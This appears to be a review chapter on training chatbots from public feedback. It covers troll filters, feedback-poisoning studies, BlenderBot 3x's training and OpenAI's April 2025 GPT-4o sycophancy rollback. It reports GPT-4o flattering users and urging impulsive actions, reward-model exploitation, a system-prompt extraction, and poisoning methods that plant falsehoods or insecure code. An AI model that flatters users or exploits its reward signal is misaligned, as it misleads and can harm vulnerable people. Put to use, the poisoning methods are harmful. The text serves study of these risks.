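SafetyMix was deliberately small because more data would have made the classification task too easy. Each experiment had about 20 imaginary users, and misclassifying a single unsafe test message added half a percentage point to the error rate. The results are averages over ten runs (five for PURR and soft bootstrapping), and the results table gives no margins of error. The drop from 31% to 12% is surely real, but a difference between 20% and 21% means little.

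The simulated trolls are also simpler than real ones. Each simulated user combines messages from different crowdworkers and follows one fixed rule for falsifying labels, whereas real people change their minds, get annoyed partway through, or behave well until a certain subject comes up. Ju and colleagues also expect the mix of trolls to differ between countries and products. They tested only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", and left open what to do with messages that nobody rates.

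A deeper problem is that the filters treat disagreement with the model as a sign of bad faith. This is reasonable in SafetyMix, where every message has a label that the team accepts as correct and only trolls contradict it, but it's much less safe with ratings of a chatbot's answers. For example, most users might give a thumbs-up to a reassuring but wrong answer about combining two medicines, while a pharmacist gives it a thumbs-down. The cross-checking model would predict a thumbs-up, so the pharmacist's rating would get a low trust value. If she asks mostly about medicines, she'll keep contradicting the model, and per-user removal may delete everything she has contributed.

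*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compares common methods for removing spammers, meaning paid annotators who label carelessly for the money. The methods were about equally good at finding spammers, but some were far more likely to remove honest annotators with minority opinions. Most spammers were statistically similar to good annotators, and their labels were often less random than honest ones. Someone who clicks the same button every time can look more consistent than someone who thinks about each case.

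The choice of filter can change what gets labelled harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from datasets of human judgements used to train chatbots. This reversed the majority's decision about whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The removed ratings therefore did not cancel out as random noise would, and a developer who filters them is also deciding what the chatbot will learn to treat as harmful.

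*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that tries to separate dissent from carelessness by looking for systematic disagreement between groups of annotators. In simulations, it recovered the true labels of a minority group that had supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. But accuracy on the minority's labels fell by about 4% on average when spam rose from nothing to 25% of all labels, since a few dissenting labels are hard to tell from a few careless ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates each annotator's reliability by assuming that every comparison has one true answer. When the majority is wrong, that assumption can make an expert who disagrees, such as a pharmacist, look unreliable.

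### Kind words for bad work

A filter for trolls also does nothing about sincere users who praise failures. Many people thank an assistant for trying, then do the task themselves. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied the effect of this on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights that shopped on a simulated website for simulated customers. Each night, the shopping model retrained on the day's attempts that a separate judge model had rated successful based on the customer's reaction. One version of this judge mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five shopping models collapsed after learning from such failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five shopping models stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks, but their performance declined afterwards.

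Ju and colleagues asked, but didn't test, whether filtering errors build up when a model learns from its users repeatedly. In Kongsilp's simulations they did. Across 97 fourteen-day runs, models that learned from a larger share of failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81). In a second simulation, of customer service, customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. Checking for good faith wouldn't have corrected those ratings, because the customers were sincere and the judge had read their reactions correctly. These models were tiny and retrained every night without a release test, so a large chatbot trained in tested batches should be less fragile.

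### Poisoning by polite users

The trolls in SafetyMix each act alone. Feedback poisoning is a more deliberate attempt to change what a shared model learns through ratings or messages. The people who do it can be polite, and they can work together.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that an ordinary user can teach a model falsehoods by writing prompts and rating the replies, without editing the replies or touching the training data. They used two open models of about seven billion weights and mixed false ratings into a larger set of ordinary feedback. When the retrained model had to choose between two statements about an imaginary creature, it chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the kind of false feedback, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%.

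Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With a hundred honest ratings for every false one, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Success depended mainly on the number of false ratings, and much less on their share of the total. The proposed explanation is that the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while honest ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for training documents. In models of up to 13 billion weights, the number of malicious documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models and their training sets grew. A company with hundreds of millions of users therefore can't assume that the honest majority will outweigh a small group.

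The results are much weaker when questions are not multiple-choice, as in most people's use of chatbots. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented creature or the false news, the models usually answered from what they had learned before. In a preliminary run in which half of 10,000 ratings were false, only 16% of answers repeated the false claim. Code was an exception, with the poisoned model writing a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions. This may be because such code was already in its training data and the ratings only had to make it more likely.

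The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, the false statement appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, but 11% is far below 51%. They couldn't test the private safeguards of commercial chatbots, so the experiments show a weakness in a way of training but don't establish that anyone could do this to ChatGPT.

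There are good reasons to doubt that the filters from SafetyMix would stop this, though Hillel and colleagues didn't try them. A safety classifier has nothing to flag in a polite message. Cross-checking needs honest labels on similar examples, and if the false claim concerns something obscure, the only ratings on the subject may come from the people spreading it. The cross-checking model would then learn the claim from some of those ratings and approve the rest. This closely resembles the gaslight setting, where nobody supplies correct labels for the difficult messages and no filter helped.

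Relying on a user's record could also cause mistakes. In the PURR example, a user whose other messages average 0.9 can keep any message with a trust value of at least 0.1, because $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9$ just reaches the threshold. This protects the pharmacist when she occasionally disagrees with the model, but it also protects anyone else with a good record. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the protection for all of them.

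### Defences that don't look for trolls

One alternative is to limit the damage that any false label can do, without trying to identify who gave it. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do this for DPO. Their method gives each pair of replies an impact score

$$s_i = \beta \left\lVert \psi(x_i, y_i^{+}) - \psi(x_i, y_i^{-}) \right\rVert,$$

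where $\psi$ turns a prompt $x_i$ and a reply into a list of numbers, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected replies, and $\beta$ is a training setting. Swapping the two replies reverses the sign of the difference but leaves its length alone. The score is therefore the same whether or not somebody has falsified the preference, and an attacker can't lower it by choosing a different label.

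If the developer believes that at most $K$ of the $N$ preferences are false, the method deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. Any remaining false labels can then shift the average training step by at most $K s_{(K+1)}/(N-K)$, where $s_{(K+1)}$ is the highest score that remains. A gentler version reduces the weight of high-scoring pairs instead of deleting them. Both versions lose useful training signal even when nobody attacks, because the pairs with the most impact are also the ones the model would have learned most from. In the team's experiments, deletion worked best when the false labels were concentrated on these high-impact pairs.

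The guarantee holds for a simple kind of model in which a fixed set of features determines the probabilities. Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for small models of other kinds. The developer also has to guess $K$. A more serious gap for a public chatbot is that the theory covers people who falsify preferences on a fixed set of examples, but a chatbot's users write the prompts and so influence which examples exist.

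A training method that copes with careless mistakes may not cope with deliberate ones. *PoisonBench* (2024) compared several preference-training methods and found that a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels was more vulnerable to poisoning. Careless errors are scattered and partly cancel out, but an attacker's errors all push the model in the same direction.

Another approach is to try to remove the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single rater who misreports their preferences can make some existing methods perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. It also proves that, with $k$ raters, any method that always makes honesty the best policy can produce an outcome $k$ times worse for the group than the ideal. The paper's compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately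 and take the median. If five raters' estimates on some quality are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the mean is 22 but the median is 3, and the last rater gains nothing by exaggerating further.

The median suits a panel of paid raters better than the public. It works only if each person has rated enough varied examples to reveal their preferences, and most ordinary users rate a handful of replies or none. The median protects only against a minority, so a coordinated group that supplied most of the ratings on an obscure subject could still move it.

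Controls on accounts are cruder but apply to any kind of feedback. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studies them on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote. Requiring a login and limiting the votes per account make manipulation more expensive because an attacker needs more accounts. A statistical test can also flag people who vote unusually, but simulated attackers evaded it by imitating ordinary voters. According to the paper, nothing would stop someone with enough money to hire real people. A login requirement may also change how honest visitors behave. The study concerns rankings, but the same controls would make false thumbs ratings more expensive.

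Automatic screening of the contributions themselves has done poorly so far. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), anomaly detectors and language models used as filters both missed most of the poisoned examples. Those examples had a different purpose, to make a model leak other contributors' data, but they too had to look like ordinary contributions. Ju and colleagues mention but didn't try human moderation, in which committed users would police the rest as Wikipedia's editors do. Those moderators would still need to know which claims about an obscure subject were true.

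Training in batches also lets the developer test for poisoning before releasing each new model. General tests probably won't be enough, because the poisoned models in Hillel and colleagues' experiments scored about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge. A more promising check would be to find subjects with unusually many similar ratings in a batch and compare the old and new models' answers on them.

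## Did training on public feedback make BlenderBot better?

Before relying on the public, Meta used paid crowdworkers to test which kinds of feedback a chatbot could learn from. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked 152 people what they would want from a chatbot that could search the web. These people suggested 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway or finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. Crowdworkers then attempted the tasks with several chatbots and judged every reply. The resulting data set is called FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search).

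A crowdworker said whether each reply was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they explained in their own words what was wrong, then picked the step that had failed. The bot might have searched for the wrong thing, overlooked the useful part of the search results, or written a poor answer for some other reason. The crowdworker corrected that step with a better search query, the relevant passage or a better reply. The bot carried on from the correction, so one bad answer didn't ruin the rest of the conversation.

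### What worked with paid crowdworkers

Xu, Ung and colleagues trained two earlier Meta chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback. Both have about 3 billion weights. They then measured the percentage of good replies and the average final rating out of 5 in new conversations with crowdworkers.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2: good replies | Final rating | SeeKeR: good replies | Final rating |
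|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Good/bad ratings, with reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Good/bad ratings, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Corrections to the faulty step | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Corrections and ratings, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

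Reranking and DIRECTOR are two ways of using good/bad ratings. In reranking, the chatbot writes several complete replies and a reward model picks the best, which helps only if one of them is good. DIRECTOR, a design by Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, steps in earlier. It gives the language model a second output, a classifier that learns from good and bad examples. For every fragment the model could write next, the classifier estimates the probability that the reply would still be acceptable. DIRECTOR combines the two outputs as

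$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(\text{good})^{\gamma},$$

where $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary probability of the fragment $x_t$, $\gamma$ sets the classifier's influence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user asks how long hamsters live, and the language model gives "Yoga" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Two" a probability of 0.3. If the classifier gives them 0.2 and 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.27, so "Two" is now more than twice as likely as "Yoga". In Arora and colleagues' own test with toxic prompts, a separate classifier judged 90% of DIRECTOR's replies safe, compared with 75% for reranking and 61% for the ordinary model.

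Corrections helped BlenderBot 2 more than ratings did, presumably because a correction contains the right answer and a rating only marks the answer as wrong. Good/bad labels alone seem to be a weak signal. Training on them raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies by three to five points, but the ratings people gave it at the end of a conversation were no higher than before the training. The choice of chatbot mattered more than any feedback. SeeKeR, which picks out the relevant knowledge before it writes a reply, did better with no feedback than BlenderBot 2 did with the best combination of feedback.

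The team also collected a second round of feedback from the retrained models and trained SeeKeR on it. This improved the results again, but only slightly. On topics absent from the training data, the overlap between the bot's words and a human-written reply rose from 20.9 to 21.5 out of 100. The team didn't have people judge this version.

All of these users were paid, followed instructions and rated every reply. The most useful feedback took the most work to give, and the public is unlikely to put in that much effort. One possible solution is to turn ordinary complaints into corrections. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained "reply correctors" to produce a better reply from a bad one and the user's comment on it. They assumed that users would rate only a fifth of the bot's messages, which is still far more than BlenderBot 3's public users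 rated.

### Clicks compared with paid judgements

For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a message was good or bad, using 94,428 clicks from the public and 22,928 messages that crowdworkers had judged. The model trained only on raw clicks was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings often contradicted the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. The model trained only on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as much data, and combining these labels with the filtered clicks gave 89.2%.

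The test favoured the crowdworkers. It used messages on which three annotators had all agreed, so a user's rating that differed from theirs counted as a mistake even if the user was right. Crowdworkers had also labelled users' messages, while users could rate only the bot's. Some of the gap is therefore due to differences between the two groups of raters, not just to carelessness among the public.

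Still, crowdworker labels were far more efficient than clicks. Training on 1,931 labels gave 82.5% accuracy on validation data, compared with 80.7% for about 80,000 clicks. Each label typically came from three people, so fewer than 6,000 paid judgements gave higher accuracy than about 80,000 free ones. Adding the clicks to those 1,931 labels raised accuracy to 83.8%, but adding them to the full set of 19,312 training labels raised it only from 88.8% to 88.9%. Clicks would therefore be of some use to a developer with little money for crowdworkers, but of almost none to one who can afford 20,000 labels, at least for predicting what crowdworkers think.

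The team then added public data sets of safe and unsafe messages. This lowered overall accuracy to 87.5% but raised accuracy on a separate safety test to 98.2%. They used this version, the "full" reward model, to train BlenderBot 3x.

### Learning from a bad reply

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples, so it can't make use of replies that people disliked. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training penalty that uses them, called "contrastive iterative negative generation".

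Suppose the bot answered the hamster question with "Yoga is relaxing", and the reward model labelled the reply bad. Training goes through the reply one fragment at a time. For the first fragment, "Yoga", the language model computes a score for everything it could have written there. The procedure takes the $k$ highest-scoring fragments other than "Yoga" and draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. If the draw produces "Two", with a score of $s^{+}$, and "Yoga" has a score of $s^{-}$, the penalty is

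$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,s^{-} - s^{+}}\big).$$

With scores of 5 for "Yoga" and 3 for "Two", the penalty is about 2.13. Training reduces it by lowering the score for "Yoga" and raising the score for "Two". At scores of 1 and 4, the penalty is only about 0.05. The procedure then does the same for the next fragment of the bad reply. Good replies get the usual penalty, $-\log p$ for each fragment. The developer adds the two penalties, with a weight $\alpha$ on the one for bad replies.

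An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of a bad fragment without choosing a replacement. The Cringe loss picks a replacement from the top choices of the same model that wrote the bad reply. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the model is already good enough to have a reasonable alternative among those choices.

The method is called "iterative" because the trained model writes new replies to the same conversations, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged set. When Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot 2 on FITS, one round raised the overlap with human-written replies from 14.9 to 17.8, compared with 16.8 for DIRECTOR. A second round left the average unchanged and lowered the score on new topics from 18.4 to 17.8, possibly because the model had started to overfit. In these experiments, the researchers assumed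 that nobody had given false labels on purpose, which Meta couldn't assume about the public.

### Which parts of the public's data helped

Xu and colleagues used the 3-billion-weight version of BlenderBot 3 to compare ways of training on the public's conversations. They first added some existing dialogue data sets, then different parts of the deployment data. The table shows how the bot's replies to held-out prompts scored on the full reward model and how much they overlapped, out of 100, with replies written by experts from the lab.

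| Training data | Reward-model score | Overlap with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| With existing dialogue data sets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| Also all users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| Also all the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Also the bot's messages, with users' own clicks as labels | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Also the bot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained on clicks | 89.5% | 16.78 |
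| Also the bot's messages that the full reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Also the bot's messages that it labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

(The paper's text gives 90.4% for the second round, but that is the figure for the first.)

Training the bot to imitate users made it worse. Many of their messages were rude or careless, and even a polite user's messages are a poor guide to what the bot should say. Training it to imitate all of its own messages changed little, because it copied its mistakes along with its good answers.

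Training directly on the clicks was almost as disappointing. It raised the reward-model score by about two points, but the overlap with experts fell below that of the original bot. Users had rated only about 4% of the bot's messages, and some of those ratings were wrong. A reward model can label the other 96% and smooth out some of the errors. Even one trained only on clicks raised the reward-model score to 89.5%.

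Paid judgements made more difference to the overlap score, which rose by 0.26 over the original bot with the click-trained reward model and by 0.96 with the full one. This suggests that the public's main contribution was the conversations, which showed what people say to a chatbot and how it fails them, and that crowdworkers supplied most of the useful judgement. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the full reward model also learned from clicks and safety data, and the team didn't test one trained only on crowdworkers' labels.

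The last three rows of the reward-model column call for particular caution because the full reward model both labelled the training data for these bots and graded the results. A bot could therefore improve its score by learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The overlap with experts is a more independent measure, and it also rose, but by little more than a point. It's also crude, since a good reply can use entirely different words from an expert's.

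### The full-size model and its human judges

Xu and colleagues therefore had people judge the full-size BlenderBot 3x. They started from OPT-175B, the language model that underlies BlenderBot 3, and trained it for three rounds with the Cringe loss. They labeled the examples with the reward model and an updated safety classifier. They also discarded good replies from conversations in which the user had written something unsafe.

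The researchers tested each version of the bot on a random sample of 213 public conversations that they hadn't used to train the reward model and that contained nothing unsafe up to the point where the bot replied. Crowdworkers judged the replies in the same way as in the earlier study of BlenderBot 3. They rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good, compared with 88.7% for BlenderBot 3x after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three.

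The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated. If crowdworkers had judged just one reply per conversation, the total gain of 9.1 points would be about three standard errors, too large to dismiss as chance. The gains from the second and third rounds, 2.2 and 3.5 points, would each be small enough to be due to chance.

This evaluation avoids letting a model grade itself, but the judges were again crowdworkers, whose opinions had largely shaped the reward model. The best check on that is feedback from the public. The team put BlenderBot 3x on the website, and in 957 conversations users liked 3.47% of its messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues don't describe assigning visitors to the two versions at random, so differences between their visitors could explain part of the improvement.

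The increase in likes is probably real, but the drop in dislikes may not be. If conversations averaged about 12 bot messages, as is usual on the website, and were split evenly between versions, the drop amounts to about 13 clicks. The changes in users' reasons for dislikes are even less certain. Users marked fewer of BlenderBot 3x's messages as off topic (0.30%, down from 0.67%) but more as nonsensical (0.52%, up from 0.38%), while crowdworkers found less nonsense than before. Users might have been marking false statements that crowdworkers missed, but with so few clicks, the increase might also be noise.

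### Training for hostile conversations

Training on general feedback did not improve safety. Xu and colleagues sorted deployment conversations by how hostile they were and tested the smaller bots on each group. In the most hostile group, the original bot gave safe replies 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the bot trained on the reward model's labels. The team suspects that safety is only one of many things the reward model scores, and that some of the replies it labelled good were unsafe.

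They then tried several additions to this training. A "canned" reply here is a prepared change of subject, like the ones on the website.

| Training | Reward-model score | Overlap with experts | Safe replies, no hostility | Safe replies, most hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's labels | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Adding unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
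| Adding one canned reply as a good example | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Adding varied canned replies as good examples | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Also adding canned replies as bad examples in safe conversations | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Also adding unsafe replies as bad examples | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

Training the bot on unsafe replies as examples to avoid often made it incoherent. The Cringe loss steered it away from insults, but it had few good examples of what to say about sensitive subjects, so its alternatives were poor. Adolphs and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness.

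Training the bot to imitate a single canned reply in unsafe conversations solved the safety problem. But the bot learned the reply so well that it changed the subject in ordinary conversations too, and its reward-model score fell sharply to 39.7%. Xu and colleagues first varied the reply's wording and inserted the topic the user had raised, so that the bot could connect the reply to it. They then added canned replies to safe conversations as bad examples. The bot learned when to change the subject and when to keep talking, and it recovered nearly all of its conversational quality.

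These safety scores are also circular, because the updated safety classifier both picked out the unsafe training examples and graded the results. Updating the classifier with data from the deployment raised its F1 score on BlenderBot 3's conversations from 51 to 98 out of 100. Its scores on three public test sets barely changed, but its score fell from 86 to 79 on a fourth, made up of messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier. The paper nevertheless describes performance on public data sets as unaffected.

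It's also unclear how much of this applies to the full-size BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues claim that it gives safer replies in challenging situations, but their human evaluation used only safe conversations, and they don't mention canned replies when describing its training. The most direct evidence for their claim is that live users marked 0.07% of its messages as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for BlenderBot 3, a difference of perhaps five clicks.

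### Repeated deployment and flattery

Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as a chatbot that would keep improving through use, but BlenderBot 3x tested only one cycle of deployment and retraining. All three rounds of Cringe training drew on conversations from the same deployment. The team then put the new bot on the website and counted its ratings, but didn't report training another version on them. The second round of FITS, with paid users, came closest to testing repeated deployment.

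The experiments therefore can't show whether a reward model's errors build up as each version learns from the last, although there was a hint that they do. After the first round, the share of replies that crowdworkers called nonsensical rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. The team checked the errors and found that the reward model was missing some obvious faults, so they added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also started using a label only when the reward model's confidence in it was above 80%. By the third round, the share of nonsensical replies had fallen to 2.5%, but it might have kept rising if the team hadn't checked the errors.

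No one measured flattery either. Crowdworkers could mark a reply as inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical, repetitive, ignoring the last message or bad for some other reason. If a user told the bot they planned to spend their savings on lottery tickets and it called the plan brilliant, none of the named faults would clearly apply, and the user might click thumbs-up. BlenderBot 3x earned over 60% more likes per message than its predecessor, and some of those likes could have been for replies like this.

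Outside researchers can look for such replies, because Meta released the conversations, the public's ratings and comments, and the crowdworkers' labels. According to Xu and colleagues, the release of about six million messages was ten times the size of any earlier one. One version of the data leaves out every conversation in which the user triggered the newer safety classifier. The tools for loading the data are part of ParlAI, Meta's software for dialogue research, which Meta stopped developing soon after the release. The code has been read-only since its owner archived it on 3 November 2023, according to a notice on ParlAI's *General Discussions* page.

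Meta doesn't appear to have announced when, or whether, it closed the public demo. The project page by Shuster and colleagues still describes the demo as live, but it also lists the release of user data as "coming next!", so the page probably hasn't been updated since before BlenderBot 3x.

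## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, just as Meta hadn't measured whether BlenderBot 3x flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by then. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for almost a year, and OpenAI counted five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in that time. The company expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and gave users little information about it.

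### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would "hopefully" follow later that day, as Fortune reported. OpenAI published a short explanation the same day and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

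Users had been sharing examples of sycophantic replies since the release. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, cited a Reddit post by someone who had proposed selling "shit on a stick". According to the post, ChatGPT called the idea genius and advised investing $30,000 in it. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* describes a user who asked whether it had been right to save a toaster rather than three cows and two cats. The chatbot answered that the choice wasn't "wrong", just "revealing".

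People share screenshots like these because they're absurd, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary questions got flattering answers. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure for that. It said the model's faults included urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, which are more worrying than the absurd answers people shared.

Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its prompt, then compared it with the one in use after the rollback. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." Even if the wording is genuine, it probably wasn't the main cause. OpenAI changed the prompt first and still went on to replace the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report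 on GPT-4o's successor, also notes that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does.

### What OpenAI gave as the cause

OpenAI published two explanations, the second more specific than the first. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

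OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to user feedback, memory and how fresh the data was. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

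OpenAI doesn't identify the primary signal or give the weight of any signal. An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this together. Suppose training scores each reply as

$$R = (1-w)P + wT,$$

where $P$ is the primary signal, $T$ is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and $w$ is the weight on clicks. Someone shares the business plan that leaves out the rent. The honest reply has $P = 0.7$ and $T = 0.4$, and the flattering reply has $P = 0.5$ and $T = 0.8$. If $w$ is 0.25, the honest reply scores 0.625 and the flattering one 0.575, so training still favours honesty.

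Now suppose another change makes the primary signal penalize flattery slightly less, raising the flattering reply's $P$ to 0.6. Without clicks, the honest reply still scores higher, at 0.7 to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.65, which is higher than the honest one. Engineers who tested each change alone would have seen no problem, and a test of the combined model would reveal the problem only if it measured flattery.

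OpenAI could test this explanation with an ablation, which means retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions, but it doesn't appear to have published one. The company called its account an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The GPT-5 system card, published three months later, mentions the episode but adds nothing about its cause. The thumbs signal seems likely to have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

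### Evidence that the problem was older

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, are more definite about the cause. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update, known internally as HH, and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But they don't describe the tests behind this finding, and "exchanges that users liked" could cover more than thumbs ratings.

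The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to an update from late March called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was sycophantic too. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". By OpenAI's account, the April update introduced the thumbs reward, so GG's sycophancy must have had another source.

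An older kind of user feedback is a plausible cause of the update's problems. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal and called the approach "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Pre-release versions trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a ranking website where visitors also choose between two replies.

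This success led engineers to keep using the signals in later updates, according to people who worked on the model, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe. One of these people described the process as training a model to copy users' preferences, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". The sources are anonymous and don't say how heavily the signals were weighted. If they are right, the model had already been trained a good deal on user approval before the thumbs reward added more.

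OpenAI chose GG to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore ended the most obvious flattery but left a milder form as the default for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update can't explain all of these cases, since it was live for only a few days and one of the dead, a California teenager, had started discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. The cases also don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises. OpenAI and others regard that as unsettled, because some of these people might have become ill anyway.

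### The decision to release it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI picked HH. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Choosing a winner in this way favours flattery even if none of the candidates has learned from users' ratings. If five versions differ only in how much they praise people, and users enjoy praise, the most flattering version will tend to win even though all five are equally accurate. OpenAI had also trained HH on approval, so the same bias could enter during both training and selection.

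Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to the new version, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI acknowledges that some of them thought the April model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI and the Times give different accounts of what the testers warned about. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. If so, employees had raised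 the problem, but the release process had no way to take their warning into account.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those in the release process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they weren't designed to catch a model that harmed well-meaning people by agreeing with them. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but hadn't yet made this work part of the release process.

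OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users or always agreeing with them. But OpenAI had no release test to check whether a new model followed that rule. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' unease, and it launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because someone will dislike the tone of almost any update, and a company that stopped for every vague objection would release very little.

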